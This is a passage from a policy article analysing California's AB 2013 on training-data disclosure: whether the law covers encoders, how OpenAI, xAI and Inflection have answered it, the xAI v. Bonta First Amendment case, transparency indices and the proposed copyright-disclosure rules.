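The law applies to any person, company or government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for Californians to use, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. It covers free and paid systems, and applies retroactively to those released since January 1, 2022. Developers must also provide a summary for any update that materially changes what a system does or how well it works, which can include fine-tuning.

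Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, finds no general exemption for small companies or for models whose weights anyone can download. BLOOM, released in July 2022, therefore seems to be covered, although the project that would have to write the summary has ended. The law does exempt systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and military or national security systems available only to federal agencies.

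AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, an analysis by a California Assembly committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement. The state's Justice Department has since asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance.

### Does the law cover encoders?

The law, as Goodwin quotes it, defines generative AI as AI that "can generate derived synthetic content", such as text, pictures or sound, that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the artificial intelligence's training data".

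An embedding model doesn't fit this definition, because it outputs vectors, which don't resemble the passages it was trained on. A classifier built on an encoder outputs a label, such as "spam". Treating that label as an imitation of the labels in the training examples would extend the law to almost all machine learning and make the word "generative" meaningless.

An encoder that has only been pretrained is a harder case, because the words it fills in imitate its training text and it can produce sentences, though poor ones. The definition requires only that a system "can" generate content and sets no minimum for quality or computation, so read literally it could include ModernBERT. A court would probably not read it that way, because ModernBERT's developers offer it for search and classification, but no court seems to have ruled on the question. The law does not cover BERT even on the literal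 reading, because Google released it in 2018.

Ettin's developers trained each encoder and its matching decoder on the same text, yet under the definition they would apparently have to give Californians a summary of it only for the decoder. This makes little practical difference, because they published the text itself.

Some search products generate text and others only retrieve it. Suppose the newspaper from the first section uses Heron to search its archive. The product returns articles that journalists wrote, so it generates nothing. If the newspaper adds a chatbot that answers readers' questions by summarizing the articles, the service generates text, and the law probably applies to it.

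It is less clear what the newspaper would then have to disclose. The law requires disclosure of data "used by the developer to train" the system or service, and the newspaper trained neither Heron nor the decoder that writes the summaries. If it had trained Heron further on MS MARCO, it would arguably have to disclose that dataset, because the encoder is part of the service. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judge in xAI's case acknowledged that a court may eventually have to decide whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from others. For now, a chatbot's training data disclosure might reveal what its search encoder was trained on, but probably only if the same company built both.

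### The twelve topics and OpenAI's answers

A summary must address at least twelve topics. AGORA's copy of the amended law, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists them. The table compares these topics with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | No source or owner named |
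| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world | General |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | General, but the law allows ranges |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | General, but the law asks for little more |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright and some is in the public domain | Hedged, with nothing on trademarks or patents |
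| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some comes through partnerships | Not answered directly |
| Personal information | Some data may include it | Hedged |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Hedged |
| Cleaning and its purpose | Various techniques, to improve performance and accuracy, and steps to reduce personal information | No technique named |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing | Answered |
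| Date of first use | 2021 | Answered |
| Synthetic data | Used | Answered |

OpenAI addresses the last three topics clearly. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and OpenAI says only that they may. The date of first use is puzzling because OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020. Perhaps it counted only the systems that the law covers.

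OpenAI's summary covers all of its systems together, so a customer can't use it to choose between two of them. Comparing OpenAI with xAI is no easier. Popular AI describes xAI's California disclosure as naming similarly broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. However, Popular AI links to a safety framework that xAI (2025) presents as complying with a different California law, so it may not be describing xAI's AB 2013 disclosure.

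xAI's July summary for Grok 4.5, written on the EU's form, is a better guide to its data (xAI, 2026). In it, xAI names its own web crawler and says that it also got data from third parties. It says it crawls the web to improve language understanding, reasoning and overall capabilities. The third-party data includes text, images, video and audio from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Like OpenAI, xAI describes its dealings with these third parties as partnerships and doesn't say there whether it paid them. The answers are about as general as OpenAI's, but they concern a single model.

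Inflection AI, a smaller company, goes through the topics one by one in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). It says more directly that some of its data is licensed and some commissioned. It also says the datasets further its mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", but this description of their purpose wouldn't help anyone judge whether the datasets were suitable.

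Developers may not disclose more detail soon. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and well short of dataset-specific. Goodwin (2026) expects other developers, many of whom had been waiting for an example, to follow these two.

Popular AI suggests that an illustrator might learn from a developer's summary which dataset to investigate and what collection period to compare with the date of a drawing. OpenAI's summary names no dataset, and its period runs from about 2018 to the present, so comparing dates would rule out almost nothing. An author would learn from it only that OpenAI may have used some kind of copyrighted work.

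### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published its limited disclosure the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues.

The state argued that xAI had no standing to sue. Bernal disagreed, because xAI had complied only in part and didn't want to disclose more, and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law. But he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win any of its three claims.

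In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company gives the example of an important dataset that it uses and OpenAI doesn't. PPC Land reports that, according to the filing, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire the dataset too if it found out.

Bernal found this too hypothetical. xAI hadn't claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that the most valuable secrets may not be at risk. A company with a new way of filtering text could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how.

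xAI's example would be stronger if the law required developers to name their datasets. The law asks for their "sources or owners", but as part of a "high-level summary", and the two phrases pull in different directions. If OpenAI's broad categories are enough, xAI has little to fear, and the public learns little. If the state can insist on names, the summaries become useful, and rivals could learn something from them. California's lawyers have reason to emphasize the first reading in court, although it makes the law sound less valuable.

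The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel or restrict companies' speech. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that laws seldom survive. California would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

California answers that the summaries are factual information about a product. In a July brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Attorney General Bonta argued that the summaries help consumers choose between models and called them "classic commercial speech", which gets less First Amendment protection.

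Bernal mostly agreed. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which asks whether the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. But the evidence on whether the law went further than necessary was still thin, and although he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, that wasn't enough for an injunction.

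The judge's point about consumers is reasonable in principle, since a hospital choosing a model would want to know whether it had been trained on medical text. But the hospital couldn't learn this from OpenAI's summary, so the state's best argument depends on more detailed disclosures than developers have made.

xAI argues that the law is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI uses the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. An incomplete list can also give fair warning of what the law requires. The open-ended list may still cause trouble for California. When the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information ends.

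The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. It is deciding only whether to block enforcement against xAI for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime.

Courts apply a relaxed test, based on the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, to some requirements to disclose facts. xAI wants to limit the test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this limit would call into question California's and New York's AI safety disclosure laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and perhaps financial and environmental disclosures. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, sides with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test because accurate information about commercial products helps people make decisions,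 and because the law doesn't seem to place an undue burden on xAI.

### How large developers score on training data

Two projects that grade AI developers' transparency give rather different impressions. According to Orr, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index found in December 2025 that the composition of training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Developers disclosed especially little about how they acquired the data and about its characteristics.

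*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded the documentation of 50 models by a cheaper method, which cost less than $3 in total. For each item on a list, software searched the web for what the developer had published, and three language models judged by majority vote whether the item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The Stanford index's May 2024 edition instead used information that developers supplied, which can reveal more but depends on their cooperation.

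xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80% in the Atlas, while most providers scored below 60%. These scores say little about training data, which accounts for only 15 of the 100 points:

- 7 points for describing the training dataset
- 6 points for describing how the developer processed it
- 2 points for an item called "knowledge count"

A developer could therefore score 85% without disclosing anything about its data, so xAI's high score is consistent with its going to court to avoid disclosing more.

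Mamirov and colleagues also totaled the points that all 50 models lost on each item. The largest losses they report were 148 points for deceptive behavior, 124 for hallucinations and 116 for child safety. If no other item lost more than 116 points, the models earned at least two thirds of the 350 points available for describing the training dataset (50 models × 7 points).

That sounds much better than the Stanford finding, but the projects may be measuring different things. A language model could well rate a fluent paragraph about "diverse sources" as detailed even though a rights holder would learn nothing from it. The Atlas also includes open models, whose developers often disclose more. OpenAI is one of the large companies that AB 2013 was mainly written about, and its summary fits the Stanford description better.

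### Why the data was chosen

Orr argues that publishing a full list of their training data still wouldn't make developers accountable, because knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it is there or how anyone could contest it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these find new pages or which they collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A list of the resulting websites would show the imbalance but not which decision caused it.

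Orr also objects that dataset documentation is usually written afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps. In practice, people build datasets by trial and error, and the tidy account hides where they could have decided differently. For example, BookCorpus's minimum of 20,000 words may have come from a search filter on Smashwords.

This criticism is largely right, but AB 2013 does require developers to explain why they cleaned their data and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. OpenAI's explanation for its cleaning, that processing improves performance and accuracy, could apply to almost any filter. If the courts allow it, the state could ask for better explanations without a new law.

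Reasons aren't sufficient either. The stated reason for C4's blocklist gave no hint of how much African American English it would remove.

### Should developers have to identify every work?

A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers of generative AI to identify the copyrighted works they trained on, rather than just summarize their training data. As introduced in February 2025, it would also let copyright owners sue for $1,000 per violation (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2025).

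Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that nobody could comply with the bill. The US Copyright Office has no list of registered works that software can read. Some registrations don't include a public sample of the work, so a company can register secret software that no developer could recognize. When someone posts a poem on a forum, the page may not show who wrote it or whether they registered it.

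Mullin adds that large companies could hire lawyers to cope with the bill, while small developers might give up. Amendments have exempted universities and government bodies, but not hobbyists or most nonprofits. California lawmakers were considering the bill again in June 2026, after it stalled the year before.

The practical objection is convincing against a duty to work out the copyright status of every text in a scrape, but much weaker against a duty to answer questions from authors. An author who knows that a book is theirs only needs to find out whether the developer has a copy, and the developer can check this without consulting the Copyright Office. BigScience's search tool for ROOTS let people do roughly this, and Xu and colleagues later made a much larger body of text searchable. Searching for exact wording would only partly solve the problem, because it would miss translations and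 wouldn't work for drawings.

In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, urged California lawmakers not to require developers even to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). Gray pointed to the company's agreements with news organizations such as the Associated Press, but those agreements are of little help to illustrators who have no publisher to negotiate for them.

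Creators argue that they can't license their work, refuse permission or ask for payment if they don't know that anyone has used it. Edward Phelan made this argument in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to the British government that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. It asks for a law requiring developers to reveal which copyrighted works they trained generative AI on, in enough detail for creators to recognize their own.

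Mullin answers that rights holders can already sue. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that in November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors brought three cases against the companies behind Grok, alleging that the companies had trained it on pirated books. But a lawsuit is an expensive way to find out whether a developer used a particular book, and an author has to suspect that it did before suing.

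The British government replied to Phelan's petition on August 27, 2026. It agreed that more transparency could help creators assert their rights, but it didn't accept the proposed duty. In its March report on copyright and AI, the government had found that people disagreed about what developers should disclose. It is now reviewing which information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. It will consider a legal duty as part of that review, and says any requirement would have to be workable and proportionate.

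Both AB 412 and Phelan's petition concern only generative AI. Even if both became law, a novelist would have the right to ask whether a chatbot had been trained on a book, but not whether a search encoder had.
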